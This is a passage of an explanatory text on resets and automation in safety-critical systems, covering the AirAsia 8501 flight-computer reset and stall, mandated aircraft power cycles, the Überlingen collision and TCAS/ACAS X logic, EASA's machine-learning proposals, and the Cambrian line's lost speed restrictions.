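The captain had commanded the same aircraft on 25 December, when the limiter warning appeared before departure. He watched the engineer reset the breakers and asked whether he could do the same if the problem came back. The engineer said he could reset whenever the instruction appeared on the warning display. For this fault the display listed only the push-buttons, so, taken literally, the answer did not cover the breakers. When the warning returned during pushback, the captain asked over the interphone about pulling a FAC breaker, and the engineer saw that day's first officer leave his seat. The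 breaker reset did not clear the fault. The engineer then replaced FAC 2, and the aircraft flew to Kuala Lumpur and back without further trouble. A workshop later found no fault in the computer he had removed.

### Why the two resets had different effects

When the pilot resets one FAC with its push-button, the other takes over. Once the pilot has switched the first computer back on and its functions have returned, the pilot can reset the second the same way, so one computer is always controlling the rudder.

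Pulling the breakers removes power from the computer itself. Each FAC has two, one for alternating current and one for direct current. Pulling the direct-current breaker first shuts the computer down at once, so it cannot move the rudder. If the alternating-current breaker is pulled first, the computer detects the loss too slowly to prevent a rudder movement of about two degrees. When FAC 1 lost power, the rudder moved only about 0.6 degrees and the autopilot corrected for it with the ailerons. When FAC 2 lost power, the rudder moved two degrees to the left, with no FAC available to correct it and the autopilot disconnected.

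In flight, a FAC that has lost power stays out of service, even after the power returns, until a pilot switches its push-button off and on. FAC 1 therefore had power again when FAC 2 lost it, but was not controlling anything. Airbus's handbook warned crews not to reset more than one computer at a time. The recorder data suggests that this crew never had both without power at once, but the aircraft still lost both sets of functions. If someone had used the button to reset FAC 1 in the few seconds between the two interruptions, one computer would probably have been working throughout.

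In the simulator, an instruction to switch both FACs off and then on appeared on the display after the breaker reset. Neither pilot on flight 8501 did this, and by then the aircraft was rolling.

### From a small rudder movement to a stall

The rudder movement rolled the aircraft to the left at six degrees per second, about twice the normal rate. Neither pilot touched his stick for nine seconds, and by then the bank had reached 54 degrees. KNKT could not establish where the first officer was looking. FAC 2's breakers are behind the first officer's seat, and a pilot has to get up to reach them.

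The first officer then moved his stick to the right and also pulled it back. The bank fell to nine degrees within two seconds. He then moved the stick fully left, perhaps because the fast roll made him feel that the aircraft was tipping over to the right, and the aircraft banked to 53 degrees again. He kept pulling back for most of the next half-minute, and the aircraft climbed at up to 11,000 feet per minute and lost speed. About 40 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the stall warning became continuous and sounded until the aircraft hit the water.

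The captain's commands made things worse. He called "level" several times, which could have meant the wings or the nose. He then called "pull down", which contradicts itself because pulling the stick raises the nose, and the first officer pulled harder.

The captain also pushed his own stick forward at times, to little effect. The A320's two sidesticks have no mechanical link, so neither pilot can feel what the other is doing, and the computers add the two signals. With one pilot pulling almost fully back and the other pushing slightly forward, the sum was still a nose-up command. Each stick has an override button that deactivates the other stick while the pilot holds it down. Holding it for more than 40 seconds keeps the other stick deactivated after release. The captain pressed his button twice, for two seconds and for five, and never announced that he was taking control. A spoken "dual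 input" alert should have sounded because both pilots were steering, but the stall warning had priority and suppressed it.

The aircraft climbed to 38,500 feet and then fell. By about 29,000 feet the crew had levelled the wings and the nose, but it was still stalled and falling at around 12,000 feet per minute. A wing stalls when its angle of attack is too high, and an aircraft falling almost flat meets the air from below, so its angle of attack can be 40 degrees even with its nose level. The pilots had practised only nose-high approaches to a stall, and the cockpit had no angle-of-attack display. The captain asked the first officer to switch to another source of air data, perhaps because he thought the instruments were wrong.

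### Crew handling, design and repeat faults

The contributing factors KNKT identified include the solder joint, the unresolved repeat faults, the power interruption and the crew's loss of control. The case against the crew is strong because the reset was not on the list of those permitted in flight, the aircraft remained controllable after it, and both pilots had trained to lower the nose at a stall warning. The first officer did push forward when the warning first sounded, and it stopped, but he then pulled back again.

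Airbus's design and documents made those errors more likely and more damaging. Upset recovery means regaining control of an aircraft from an extreme attitude. The company had written in its crew training manual that the A320's protections "eliminate the need for upset recovery maneuvers to be trained". That reasoning holds only while the protections are working. Indonesia AirAsia's training manual, approved by the Indonesian regulator, included upset recovery, but the airline had not given these pilots that training on the A320. The regulator's audits missed the omission.

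The crew also had no approved way to silence a genuine warning that kept returning. A cancel button on the warning panel would have silenced it, as KNKT confirmed in a simulator, but Airbus reserved the button for false warnings. A crew following the rules had to keep resetting the computer or put up with the chime.

The most avoidable failure was in maintenance. The airline logged 23 problems with the limiter in 2014, most of them in the last three months. Its engineers usually reset a computer and ran a self-test, which passed. Airbus's troubleshooting manual required them to replace the limiter's electronic module if the fault persisted, but a passed test ended the procedure before that step. The airline also had a special process for repetitive defects, meaning those that remained after three repair attempts in three days or recurred within seven flights. But because each passed test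 closed the report, engineers treated the next failure as a new defect.

The records understated how often the limiter was failing. On 19 December it failed 22 times on two flights, but the airline's defect system logged only one event. Between 21 and 27 December pilots filed two reports, while the flight recorder registered at least nine failures. The aircraft's automatic fault printouts would have shown some of the missing failures, but the airline did not enter them in the database it used to find repeat defects. Airbus had known about cracking solder in these units since 1993 and had improved them twice. This aircraft's unit already had both improvements, so better monitoring was the remaining safeguard.

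The crew's handling turned a recoverable upset into a crash, but replacing one electronic module would have removed their reason to attempt the reset.

### The rules for resets in flight

In the 2014 handbook that AirAsia's crews used, Airbus described resets as a remedy for a computer that behaves abnormally after, for example, a brief electrical disturbance. On the ground, crews could reset almost any computer, with exceptions such as the engine controls while an engine was running. In flight, they could "as a general rule" reset only the computers listed in a table or in special bulletins. Both pilots had to check that they had the right circuit breaker. If a breaker had tripped by itself, they were not to reset it unless the captain judged that doing so was necessary for safety.

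The next sentence required crews to "consider and fully understand the consequences" before acting on any other computer. Airbus intended this to allow for unusual cases, for instance after consulting the manufacturer. KNKT found the wording ambiguous because a captain who had seen the reset work on the ground might believe that he understood it. Airbus's documents did not describe what pulling the FAC breakers in flight would do.

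KNKT did not turn that finding into a recommendation. It asked Airbus to consider giving crews a way to manage repeated warnings, and to review its standard spoken calls for all phases of flight. It told the airline to stress those calls and the procedure for taking over control. It asked the Indonesian regulator to make sure airlines could detect repeat faults and gave their pilots upset training. KNKT also urged the FAA and its European counterpart to make upset training mandatory before the planned date of 2019. The airline reported its own changes, including upset and stall recovery training and a review of its circuit-breaker policy.

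### Resets that regulators require

Regulators sometimes order airlines to cut the power to an aircraft's computers. The FAA did so for the Boeing 787 in a directive in the Federal Register (2015). Laboratory tests had shown that a software counter in each generator control unit would overflow, or exceed its maximum value, after 248 days of continuous power. The unit would then enter "failsafe mode" and stop supplying power. If a 787's four main units had all started at the same time, they would all stop at the same time, whatever the phase of flight. The aircraft would lose all alternating-current power, and the crew could lose control.

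The directive does not give the size of the counter, but the figure fits a common design. A signed 32-bit counter can count up to 2³¹ − 1. If it counts hundredths of a second, it overflows after

2³¹ ÷ 100 ÷ 86,400 = 248.6 days

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. Four generators protect against a random failure in one of them, but here identical software and a shared starting time would defeat all four.

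The FAA ordered a complete power-down at least every 120 days, at an estimated cost of one hour's labour, or $85. An airline that missed one power-down would still reach the next, at 240 days, before the overflow. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) replaced the power-downs with a requirement to install new software.

The Airbus A350 had to be reset much more often. On some aircraft in service, electronic systems had lost communication with the onboard network, and analysis showed that this could happen after 149 hours of continuous power, a little over six days. The effects ranged from a loss of redundancy to the complete loss of a function. From August 2017 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) required a power cycle on the ground at least every 149 hours to reset an internal timer. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2017-0129R1* (2018), a revision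 that took effect in July 2019, let airlines stop doing this once they installed new software. EASA did not publish the arithmetic behind the timer.

Unlike the reset on flight 8501, these resets deal with the fault itself, because a restart sets the counter or timer back to its initial value. They are also done on the ground, when nobody depends on the computers and engineers have time to check them afterwards. Even a routine restart can lose data, as happened with the signalling on the Cambrian line in Wales, so that check is important.

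### The 2025 return to earlier software

On 28 November 2025 EASA issued an emergency directive for another of the A320 family's flight control computers, the elevator aileron computer (ELAC), which normally controls the aircraft's pitch. An A320 had briefly lowered its nose without a command. The autopilot stayed engaged and the aircraft lost little height, according to the American version of the directive, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026). Scramble's *EASA issues EAD for A320-family* (2025) links the event to a JetBlue flight from Cancun to Newark on 30 October.

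AirlineGeeks' *A320 Fleet Hit With Emergency Flight-Control Directive* reports the manufacturer's explanation that intense solar radiation could corrupt flight control data. Energetic particles can change a stored 0 to a 1 in a computer's memory. EASA was more cautious and called an ELAC malfunction a "possible contributing factor" in its directive, which the forum post *EASA Emergency Airworthiness Directive A320* (2025) quotes. The agency said that, in the worst case, the elevator could move violently enough to exceed the aircraft's structural limits.

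Hepher (2025) reported for Reuters, in *Airbus A320 repairs must be before next flight, bulletin shows*, that airlines had to make the repairs before the next flight, except for a flight to a repair base. Thales, which makes the computer, told Reuters it was not responsible for the software behind the function in question.

EASA's *AD 2025-0268-E* (2025) identifies the affected computer as version L104 and the acceptable one as L103+, so the remedy for many aircraft was to go back a version. ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025) reports that the order covered around 6,000 aircraft and that the software fix, essentially the reversal of a recent update, took a few hours at most. Older aircraft needed new hardware. A reset alone would have restarted the same vulnerable software. In July 2026, EASA's *AD 2026-0134* (2026), a further directive on replacing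 the ELAC, replaced the emergency order.

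## Überlingen, where the collision warning and the controller disagreed

A Tupolev Tu-154M airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided near the German town of Überlingen, on Lake Constance, on the night of 1 July 2002, killing all 71 people aboard. The Tupolev was carrying 60 passengers and nine crew from Moscow to Barcelona, and the Boeing was flying from Bergamo to Brussels with two pilots. Both aircraft had working collision avoidance computers. The Tupolev's computer advised a climb and the Boeing's a descent, but an air traffic controller had just ordered the Tupolev to descend, and its crew obeyed him. Unlike the automation that the 737 MAX pilots had struggled to override, the Tupolev's computer was right.

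### How TCAS works

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is a last resort for when the controller has failed to keep two aircraft apart. It sends radio signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their altitude. TCAS calculates the distance from the delay before each reply and uses a directional antenna to estimate a rough bearing. It does not depend on equipment on the ground.

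Distance alone is a poor measure of danger, because a fast jet ten miles away arrives sooner than a slow propeller aircraft at the same distance. As EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), a handbook from Europe's air traffic management organisation, describes, TCAS therefore estimates the time left until the two aircraft are closest:

time to closest approach = distance ÷ closing speed

Figures in BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the German accident investigators' report on the collision, show the formula at work. In the 14 seconds between the first and second alerts, the distance shrank from 9.94 to 7.11 nautical miles, or 0.202 miles per second. At the second alert the estimate was

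7.11 ÷ 0.202 = 35 seconds

and the aircraft collided 36 seconds later. The formula fails when two aircraft drift together slowly, since the estimated time stays long even when they are very close. TCAS therefore also reacts to any aircraft within a fixed distance, up to 1.1 nautical miles at high altitude, if the altitudes are close too.

At cruising height, TCAS first issues a traffic advisory about 48 seconds before closest approach, prompting the crew to look for the other aircraft. At about 35 seconds, it issues a resolution advisory, which gives a vertical manoeuvre such as "climb, climb". TCAS does not advise turns because its bearings are too inaccurate.

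If both aircraft have TCAS, their computers exchange data through the transponders so that one crew receives advice to climb and the other to descend. Over Überlingen the aircraft were about 50 feet apart in height, with the Boeing slightly lower. TCAS therefore advised the Boeing's crew to descend, so that the two paths would not cross.

On most aircraft TCAS is not connected to the autopilot, so its advice has no effect until a pilot follows it. The pilot disconnects the autopilot and has five seconds to start the climb or descent, which should reach 1,500 feet per minute. Each aircraft's computer calculates its advice on the assumption that the other crew will follow theirs.

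### The controller's order

The Zurich control centre was handling both aircraft. One controller was doing the work of several people at two workstations, each with its own radio frequency and a radar screen set to a different range. His colleague had gone to rest, a practice managers had tolerated for years. In the last five minutes, the remaining controller was mostly occupied with a delayed Airbus approaching another airport.

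Technicians were working on the radar system that night and had put the controller's screens into a fallback mode without the visual conflict alert, which would normally have warned him two minutes ahead. The screen did not show that the alert was missing, and he did not know. An audible alert sounded 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the room noticed it. The technicians had also switched off the main telephone lines, and the backup had a fault. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the conflict on their own equipment about two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to call Zurich.

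| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews receive a traffic advisory |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | The Tupolev's pilot pushes the nose down. TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 34 | The Boeing's captain has disconnected the autopilot and begins to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his order, and the Tupolev crew acknowledges it |
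| 22 | TCAS advises the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing crew reports a "TCAS descent", which the controller does not hear |
| 8 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The controller's order to descend came too late to preserve the required separation, since the Tupolev would have had to descend 1,000 feet in seven seconds. But the order could still have prevented the collision. Both aircraft had descended about 1,100 feet when they collided, so if either had stayed level, they would have missed each other by roughly that much.

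Five men were in the Tupolev's cockpit. An instructor, who was in command, was supervising the pilot flying. A third pilot, sitting behind them with no official role, pointed out that TCAS was advising a climb. The instructor answered that the controller was "guiding us down". The third pilot asked, "descend?", and the controller's second call cut the discussion short. In that call, the controller said the other aircraft was on their right, although it was on their left.

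The controller saw that the Tupolev was descending and turned back to the Airbus. He could not know that the Boeing was descending too. TCAS did not send its advice to the ground, his radar picture refreshed only every 12 seconds, and the Boeing crew's report overlapped with a call from the Airbus on his other frequency.

### The rules in 2002

The Boeing crew's choice was simple. They had received no conflicting order, and their airline's manual required them to follow a resolution advisory at once and never to manoeuvre against it. They had practised this in a simulator.

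The Tupolev crew could find support for following either TCAS or the controller. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets international aviation standards, described TCAS as an aid and left pilots to use their "best judgement and full authority" to resolve a conflict. It also warned that manoeuvring against an advisory "must be avoided", but the warning appeared in an annex made up mainly of technical specifications. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, but also instructed pilots to follow it when the two conflicted. The Tupolev's operations manual ranked the controller's instructions among the most important means of avoiding a collision and TCAS as an additional one, but another chapter prohibited any manoeuvre against TCAS advice.

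Russia's published right-of-way rules also required a pilot who saw another aircraft on the left at the same altitude to descend. This matched the crew's situation exactly, but the rule did not apply in Germany.

The crew had good reason to start descending, because the controller's order came seven seconds before TCAS advised them to climb. Continuing the descent was harder to defend, because their own manual prohibited manoeuvring against TCAS advice. But they had never practised with TCAS in a simulator, and neither pilot had encountered a real advisory. The BFU listed their descent and the controller's late order as immediate causes of the accident, and the incomplete and partly contradictory rules as a systemic cause.

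### Advice takes precedence over the controller

The BFU concluded that the only workable procedure was for every crew to follow a TCAS advisory immediately. TCAS issues an advisory only when other safeguards have failed, and by then there is no time to consult anyone. The pilot also has "no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give", because a crew that does the opposite cannot see that the other aircraft has received complementary advice.

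Three months after the collision, the investigators asked ICAO to require pilots to follow an advisory whatever the controller said. The rules now require this unless following the advisory would endanger the aircraft, and pilots must never manoeuvre against one. A stall warning still takes priority, and a ground proximity warning suppresses the advisory. IATA, the airlines' trade association, tells crews to notify the controller immediately of any advisory that takes them off their clearance and to return to the last assigned level once the conflict is over. Once an aircraft leaves its clearance to follow an advisory, the controller is no longer responsible for separating it from other aircraft affected by the manoeuvre.

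Controllers at some centres can now see TCAS advice on their screens, as the investigators recommended, but the benefit is disputed. TCAS can reverse its advice during an encounter, and *TCAS RA Reversal* quotes a warning that even a few seconds' delay could be significant. A controller might then act on advice that the crew is no longer following.

### The missing reversal

Both aircraft carried TCAS version 7.0, which could reverse its advice if one crew did not comply. It could have advised the Boeing's crew to climb while the Tupolev continued to descend. The software allowed a reversal only if the aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction, a condition meant to prevent frequent reversals that would reduce pilots' trust. Over Überlingen, the two aircraft descended at similar rates on crossing courses and their altitudes stayed within 100 feet of each other, so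 TCAS did not reverse its advice.

Engineers had proposed a correction to the reversal logic in 2000, before the Überlingen collision, according to EUROCONTROL's *SIR Final Report* (2004). In January 2001, two Japanese airliners carrying 677 people nearly collided after one crew followed a controller's order to descend instead of the collision warning system's advice to climb. The last-second manoeuvres injured 100 people. In the five years after Überlingen, observers recorded eight more cases in European airspace in which the logic failed to reverse its advice.

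Version 7.1 checks whether each aircraft is moving in the advised direction. If both are climbing or both descending, it can reverse the advice to the crew that is complying and change the other crew's advice to match what they are already doing. It waits ten seconds after the first advisory and does not reverse in the last four seconds, when a pilot could not respond in time. That would have left about 22 seconds in which to reverse the advice over Überlingen. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) evaluated the new version in more than eight million simulated encounters based on real US radar tracks, including ones in which a pilot ignores the advice.

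Europe required version 7.1 on new aircraft from March 2012 and on all large civil aircraft from December 2015, more than thirteen years after the collision.

### How often pilots comply

Pilots still often fail to follow TCAS advice accurately. EUROCONTROL analysed a year of radar data from the late 2010s, covering about nine million flight hours over the busiest part of Europe. Crews received 1,242 initial advisories, about three and a half a day. Pilots were following 55 per cent of them correctly after eight seconds and 54 per cent after twelve.

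The remaining 45 per cent includes pilots who manoeuvred in the right direction but too weakly or too strongly, as well as those who did nothing or did the opposite. Many advisories also look unnecessary from the cockpit. In most cases the aircraft were still more than 800 feet apart vertically and 1.6 nautical miles horizontally, and 64 per cent of the initial advisories were instructions only to level off. A crew that already expects to level off in a few seconds may see little reason to hurry.

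The wording of alerts has also caused pilot errors. TCAS II version 7.0 used the phrase "adjust vertical speed, adjust" to call for a slower climb or descent, but some pilots climbed or descended faster instead. A study of French airspace found 15 such responses in 2004 and 2005. Version 7.1 replaced the phrase with "level off, level off".

In simulations, TCAS version 7.1 cuts the risk of collision to 4.9 per cent of the risk without TCAS. EUROCONTROL calls the pilots' response the most important single factor in the system's performance, which is a strong argument for flying the manoeuvre automatically.

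### Manoeuvres that start without the pilot

Airbus connects TCAS to the autopilot on all A350s and A380s and on newly built aircraft of some other types. If the autopilot is on when an advisory arrives, it flies the manoeuvre while the pilots check that the vertical speed reaches the green zone on their display. A pilot can also disconnect the autopilot and fly the same manoeuvre by hand, guided by the display. By September 2021 about a third of A330s and of the A320 family had the function enabled.

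The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which entered service on US Air Force F-16 fighters in 2014, goes further by taking control of the aircraft. A computer compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map. At the last moment when recovery is still possible, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at about five times the force of gravity, and then returns control. The pilot can stop the manoeuvre with a paddle switch on the stick. The system is a form of the runtime assurance described earlier, with the pilot in place of the complex controller. Its designers ranked avoiding harm and not impeding the pilot above preventing a crash, so it intervenes only when an alert pilot would normally have pulled up already. It is therefore most useful when the pilot is unconscious or disoriented.

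Garmin's Autoland chooses an airport, flies there, lands and stops the aircraft. A passenger can start it with a button, and it can start itself if the pilots seem to be incapacitated. Pressing the autopilot disconnect button cancels it.

Garmin Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, on a Beechcraft King Air 200 that had left Aspen, Colorado. The cabin lost pressure rapidly, McMillin reports in *Super King Air 200 Deploys Garmin Autoland During Depressurization*. FLYING's *Garmin’s Autoland Passes First Real-World Test* reports that Autoland activated itself at 23,000 feet. The two pilots were conscious and, according to heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*, put on oxygen masks and decided to leave the system engaged. After some initial confusion, they monitored it because the flying conditions were complex,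 and it landed safely near Denver. The aircraft flew on to Oklahoma City the next day at 11,000 feet (Thurber, 2025, *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation*).

One landing is little evidence of how reliable the system is, and these pilots could have taken over if it had gone wrong. It does show that an automatic manoeuvre pilots can cancel is useful when they are busy with another problem, because they can let it continue. The manoeuvre goes ahead if they do nothing, whereas a crew that does nothing with ordinary TCAS has ignored its advice.

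This helps with late and weak responses but might not have saved the Tupolev. Its crew had decided to descend and switched off the autopilot's pitch control in the same second that the advice to climb arrived.

### How ACAS X chooses its advice

TCAS follows a long set of fixed rules, and correcting one weakness, such as the missing reversal, took years. Its successor, ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X), replaces most of those rules with a table of numbers computed before the system is installed.

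The designers start with a statistical model of how aircraft move, including how pilots respond to advice. They assign a very high cost to a collision and smaller costs to disturbances such as an unnecessary alert or a reversal. An optimisation method called dynamic programming then works backwards from the moment of closest approach. For each situation *s* and possible advice *a*, including no advice, it calculates

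*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *c*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × *V*(*s*′)

Here *c* is the immediate cost of the advice, *P* is the probability that situation *s*′ follows, and *V*(*s*′) is the lowest expected cost from *s*′ onward. The best advice has the lowest *Q*.

Suppose the system assigns a penalty of 10,000 points to a collision and 20 to an alert. If waiting another second carries a 0.1 per cent risk of collision, the expected penalty for waiting is 10. An immediate alert that cuts the risk to 0.02 per cent has an expected penalty of 20 + 2 = 22, so the system waits. If the risks later rise to 1 per cent with waiting and 0.1 per cent with an alert, the expected penalties are 100 and 30, and the system alerts the crew.

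In flight, ACAS X estimates the other aircraft's possible positions and speeds about once a second. It assigns probabilities to them because its sensors are imperfect, and uses these to find the best advice in the table. Designers can change the system's behaviour by changing the penalties or the model and computing a new table.

In a European validation study covering 12 million simulated flight hours, ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft, cut advisories from 1,624 to 638. Collision risk fell from 4.9 per cent of the unprotected level to between 3.7 and 4.2 per cent. The reduction was larger, about 47 per cent, when one pilot ignored the advice. TCAS still did better in some encounters between 5,000 and 13,500 feet where both aircraft had collision avoidance equipment. These figures depend on how well the simulated encounters resemble real ones.

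ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* accepts ACAS X as an alternative that works alongside TCAS version 7.1, and the EU regulation published on EUR-Lex in February 2025 does the same for ACAS Xa. In April 2025, it was still unclear when manufacturers would have equipment ready.

### EASA's proposals for machine learning

The ACAS X table comes from optimisation and does not learn or change in service. Engineers can test it against the model that produced it. It is harder to show that a neural network will act correctly in situations its training examples did not cover.

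EASA sorts such systems by how much authority they leave to people:

- At Level 1, the system assists a person, for example by presenting information or suggesting a decision.
- At Level 2, the person and the system work as a team. The system may carry out decisions itself, under human oversight.
- At Level 3, the system decides and acts largely by itself. In the lower half of this level a person can still override it, and in the upper half nobody can.

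TCAS contains no machine learning, but its advice resembles Level 1 and the Airbus automatic manoeuvre resembles Level 2.

In November 2025 EASA published its first regulatory proposal on the subject, covering Levels 1 and 2, and took comments until February 2026. The proposal sets out how developers should manage training data, show that a model performs as intended, explain its output to users and design for human oversight. EASA planned a second proposal to apply this material to particular fields of aviation. SAE International and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation electronics, have been writing a joint industry standard for developing machine-learning products for aircraft and air traffic control, known as ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe.

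The proposal stems from the EU's AI Act, which requires that people can disregard or override the output of high-risk systems and can bring them to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. The Act does not apply these requirements directly to certified aircraft, but EU lawmakers must take them into account when writing aviation rules. A stop button is poorly suited to aircraft systems that must be fail-operational. Überlingen also shows why an unrestricted right to override a coordinated system is dangerous, since the person overriding it may not know what the other half is doing.

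Pilots' unions, including the European Cockpit Association, object mainly to using automation to justify smaller crews. They argue that a second pilot catches errors and handles situations that designers did not foresee. EASA partly agreed in 2025, when it concluded that, in present cockpits, having one pilot at the controls during cruise could not be shown to be as safe as having two. The Tupolev case fits neither side's argument well, because one of the extra people in the cockpit questioned the descent but the crew continued it.

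Manufacturers have difficulty applying established software assurance to trained networks. It involves tracing each piece of code to a written requirement, but a trained network has no individual lines that correspond to a requirement such as "detect the runway". Developers have to rely instead on evidence about the data, the training and the tests, and they need more of it when the system has more authority.

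## The Cambrian line, where signalling restarted without its speed limits

On the morning of 20 October 2017, four trains ran along the Cambrian Coast line in Wales without the temporary speed restrictions that protected people at its level crossings. One of them went through a 30 km/h restriction at about 80 km/h, though no accident followed. The computer that sends speed limits to the trains had restarted the night before and lost the temporary ones, but a screen in the control centre still showed them in force. The crew of AirAsia 8501 could hardly miss that the reset had disconnected their autopilot, but no alarm alerted the people running the Cambrian line to the lost restrictions.

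### Signalling inside the cab

The Cambrian lines run from Shrewsbury to Aberystwyth and Pwllheli. Since 2011 they have used a pilot installation of the European Rail Traffic Management System (ERTMS), which replaces signals beside the track with a display in the driver's cab. RAIB, the British rail accident investigator, describes how it works in *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019).

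A computer called the radio block centre (RBC) sends each train a movement authority by radio, which is permission to travel over a specified stretch of track. The RBC works out the authority from the track layout, gradients, speed limits and train positions. A second computer, the interlocking, first checks that the route does not conflict with another. The cab display marks the highest permitted speed on a speedometer, and equipment on the train enforces it.

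Temporary speed restrictions reach the RBC through a separate server called GEST, from the French for managing temporary signalling. Signallers at the Machynlleth control centre type each restriction into the GEST terminal. The server stores a copy and passes the restriction to the RBC, which includes it in the movement authorities. The RBC reports back which restrictions it holds, and the terminal marks them on a track diagram, with green flags if they match what the signallers entered and red flags if they don't.

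In October 2017 there were seven temporary speed restrictions, all at level crossings where users could not otherwise see a train early enough. A person who has 24 seconds' warning of a train at 30 km/h has 9 seconds if it comes at 80 km/h. There were no speed signs beside the track. Drivers were supposed to read about the restrictions in weekly notices, but the system's safety did not depend on drivers remembering them.

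### The night of 19 October

Just after 23:00, equipment on a train at Machynlleth station requested part of a movement authority that the train had already given up. The RBC had since allocated that part to another train. Two trains must never hold permission for the same piece of track, so the programmers had written the RBC to perform a restart, called a rollover, when it detected such a conflict. During the rollover, the three trains in the area received no movement authorities. That was safe, so this part of the design worked as intended.

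Rollovers happened 10 to 12 times a year. Failures of the RBC's software affected the train service more than three times as often as its reliability target allowed. Most of these failures only delayed trains, but every rollover also required the system to restore the signalling with all its data.

The RBC kept permanent speed limits in non-volatile memory but temporary restrictions in volatile memory, which a restart erases. After each rollover, the GEST server was supposed to send the RBC its stored copy of the temporary restrictions. The signallers then compared the restrictions on the terminal with a printed list beside it. If the two matched, they clicked a button to unlock the RBC, and trains could move again.

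That night the GEST server sent none of the restrictions to the RBC, but the terminal showed them all with green flags and enabled the unlock button. The signallers let the last trains of the day go at about 23:19.

Passenger services resumed at 07:17, and the first three drivers over the affected line reported nothing wrong. At about 10:02 the fourth train, the 08:52 from Machynlleth to Pwllheli, passed through the 30 km/h restriction between Barmouth and Llanaber at about 80 km/h. Its driver then reported a fault with the display, and a technician found that no train was receiving temporary speed restrictions.

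This restriction had been in place since 2014, although industry rules normally limit temporary restrictions to six months. Network Rail, which owns the line, had planned to close or upgrade the crossings rather than lower the speed permanently. If it had made the limit permanent, the RBC would have kept it through the restart.

### Why the screen stayed green

The program on the GEST server had several threads, or parts that run side by side. One thread exchanged data with the RBC and another with the signallers' terminal. The Operation thread passed restrictions between these two in both directions and compared what the signallers had entered with what the RBC held.

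Engineers later built a replica of the system in France and reproduced the failure by stopping only the Operation thread. The two threads on either side of it kept confirming every half second that their links were working, and the server appeared normal. An alarm would have alerted staff if either link had broken, but nothing monitored the Operation thread.

The software specification called for the terminal to refresh the restrictions periodically, but in the finished program the Operation thread sent restriction data only when something had changed. When the thread stopped, the terminal received no data, just as it would if no restrictions had changed, so it went on showing what it had received before the restart.

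The signallers' check could not detect this, however carefully they did it, because they were comparing a printed list of the intended restrictions with a stored record of the same restrictions. The two would match whatever the RBC held.

The signallers were unlikely to notice the few signs of the failure. In a normal rollover, the flags turn red, disappear and come back in green one at a time. If the Operation thread has stopped, they all come back green at once, but the signallers had no instruction to watch for this. When the thread stopped, the server would also have briefly shown the message "unknown exception" on a screen in an equipment room where nobody normally works. Neither the signallers' training nor the manual mentioned that message. Trying to change a restriction would have produced an error on the terminal, but nobody had a reason to change one that night.

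Simon French, the Chief Inspector of Rail Accidents, said in a statement that RAIB published with the report that digital railways "need to detect when they have failed" and must report the failure to those who need to know, in this case the signallers.

High Speed 1 (HS1), the high-speed line into London St Pancras, handles restrictions differently, although the same supplier designed its signalling. Its operator explained the difference to the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), the British rail regulator, which reproduced the reply in a letter to the investigators (Stewart, 2020, in *RAIB Report*). On HS1 the interlocking itself stores the restrictions. If the control room's computer restarts, it reads the complete state of the line back from the interlocking, so the screen cannot keep showing out-of-date information. Staff can also set some restrictions with a physical switch in a signalling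 room and padlock it, and a power cut does not affect the switch.

### When two failure rates can be multiplied

The European specification for ERTMS allowed the trackside equipment about one dangerous failure in a billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour), which requires safety integrity level (SIL) 4. The GEST server met only SIL 2, which allows up to one in a million hours (10⁻⁶ per hour). The supplier, Ansaldo STS (now part of Hitachi STS), relied on the signallers' check to make up the difference.

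Two weaker safeguards can add up to a strong one if they fail independently. The 2018 edition of the signalling standard EN 50129, in its Dutch publication, NEN's *Railway applications* (2018), includes an approximate formula for two independent items, A and B. Written with *λ* for the rate of dangerous failures and *T* for the time needed to find a fault and bring the system to a safe state, it is

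*λ* ≈ *λ*ᴀ × *λ*ʙ × (*T*ᴀ + *T*ʙ)

The times matter because both safeguards are down together only if the second fails before anyone has dealt with the first. Suppose each safeguard fails once in a million hours and staff deal with any fault within 24 hours. The combined rate is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × (24 + 24) = 4.8 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour

This is about twenty times better than the required 10⁻⁹.

Now suppose that 1 per cent of the failures have a cause that disables both safeguards at once. These alone occur at a rate of

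0.01 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁸ per hour

This is ten times the permitted rate and about 200 times the rate for independent failures. To meet the target, fewer than about one failure in a thousand could have a shared cause. When the Operation thread stopped, it both withheld the restrictions from the RBC and left the old flags on the terminal. The shared fraction for that failure was therefore 100 per cent, and the signallers' check added no protection. That left the server's own failure rate of 10⁻⁶, which is a thousand times the permitted rate.

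Slow detection would have been a problem even without a shared cause. The reloading function was needed only after a rollover, roughly once a month. If a fault in either safeguard stayed hidden for a month, or 730 hours, the formula would give

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × (730 + 730) = 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour

which just misses the target.

These rates are illustrative, and a signaller reading a list does not fail at a constant hourly rate the way a relay might. The shared fraction is also hard to know. *Common cause failures in safety-instrumented systems*, a paper on the Norwegian oil and gas industry, reports that engineers often assume a figure for it and that few outside nuclear power had systematically checked such figures against experience. The formula also covers only random faults, not design errors like the one in GEST.

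### Three standards and what slipped past them

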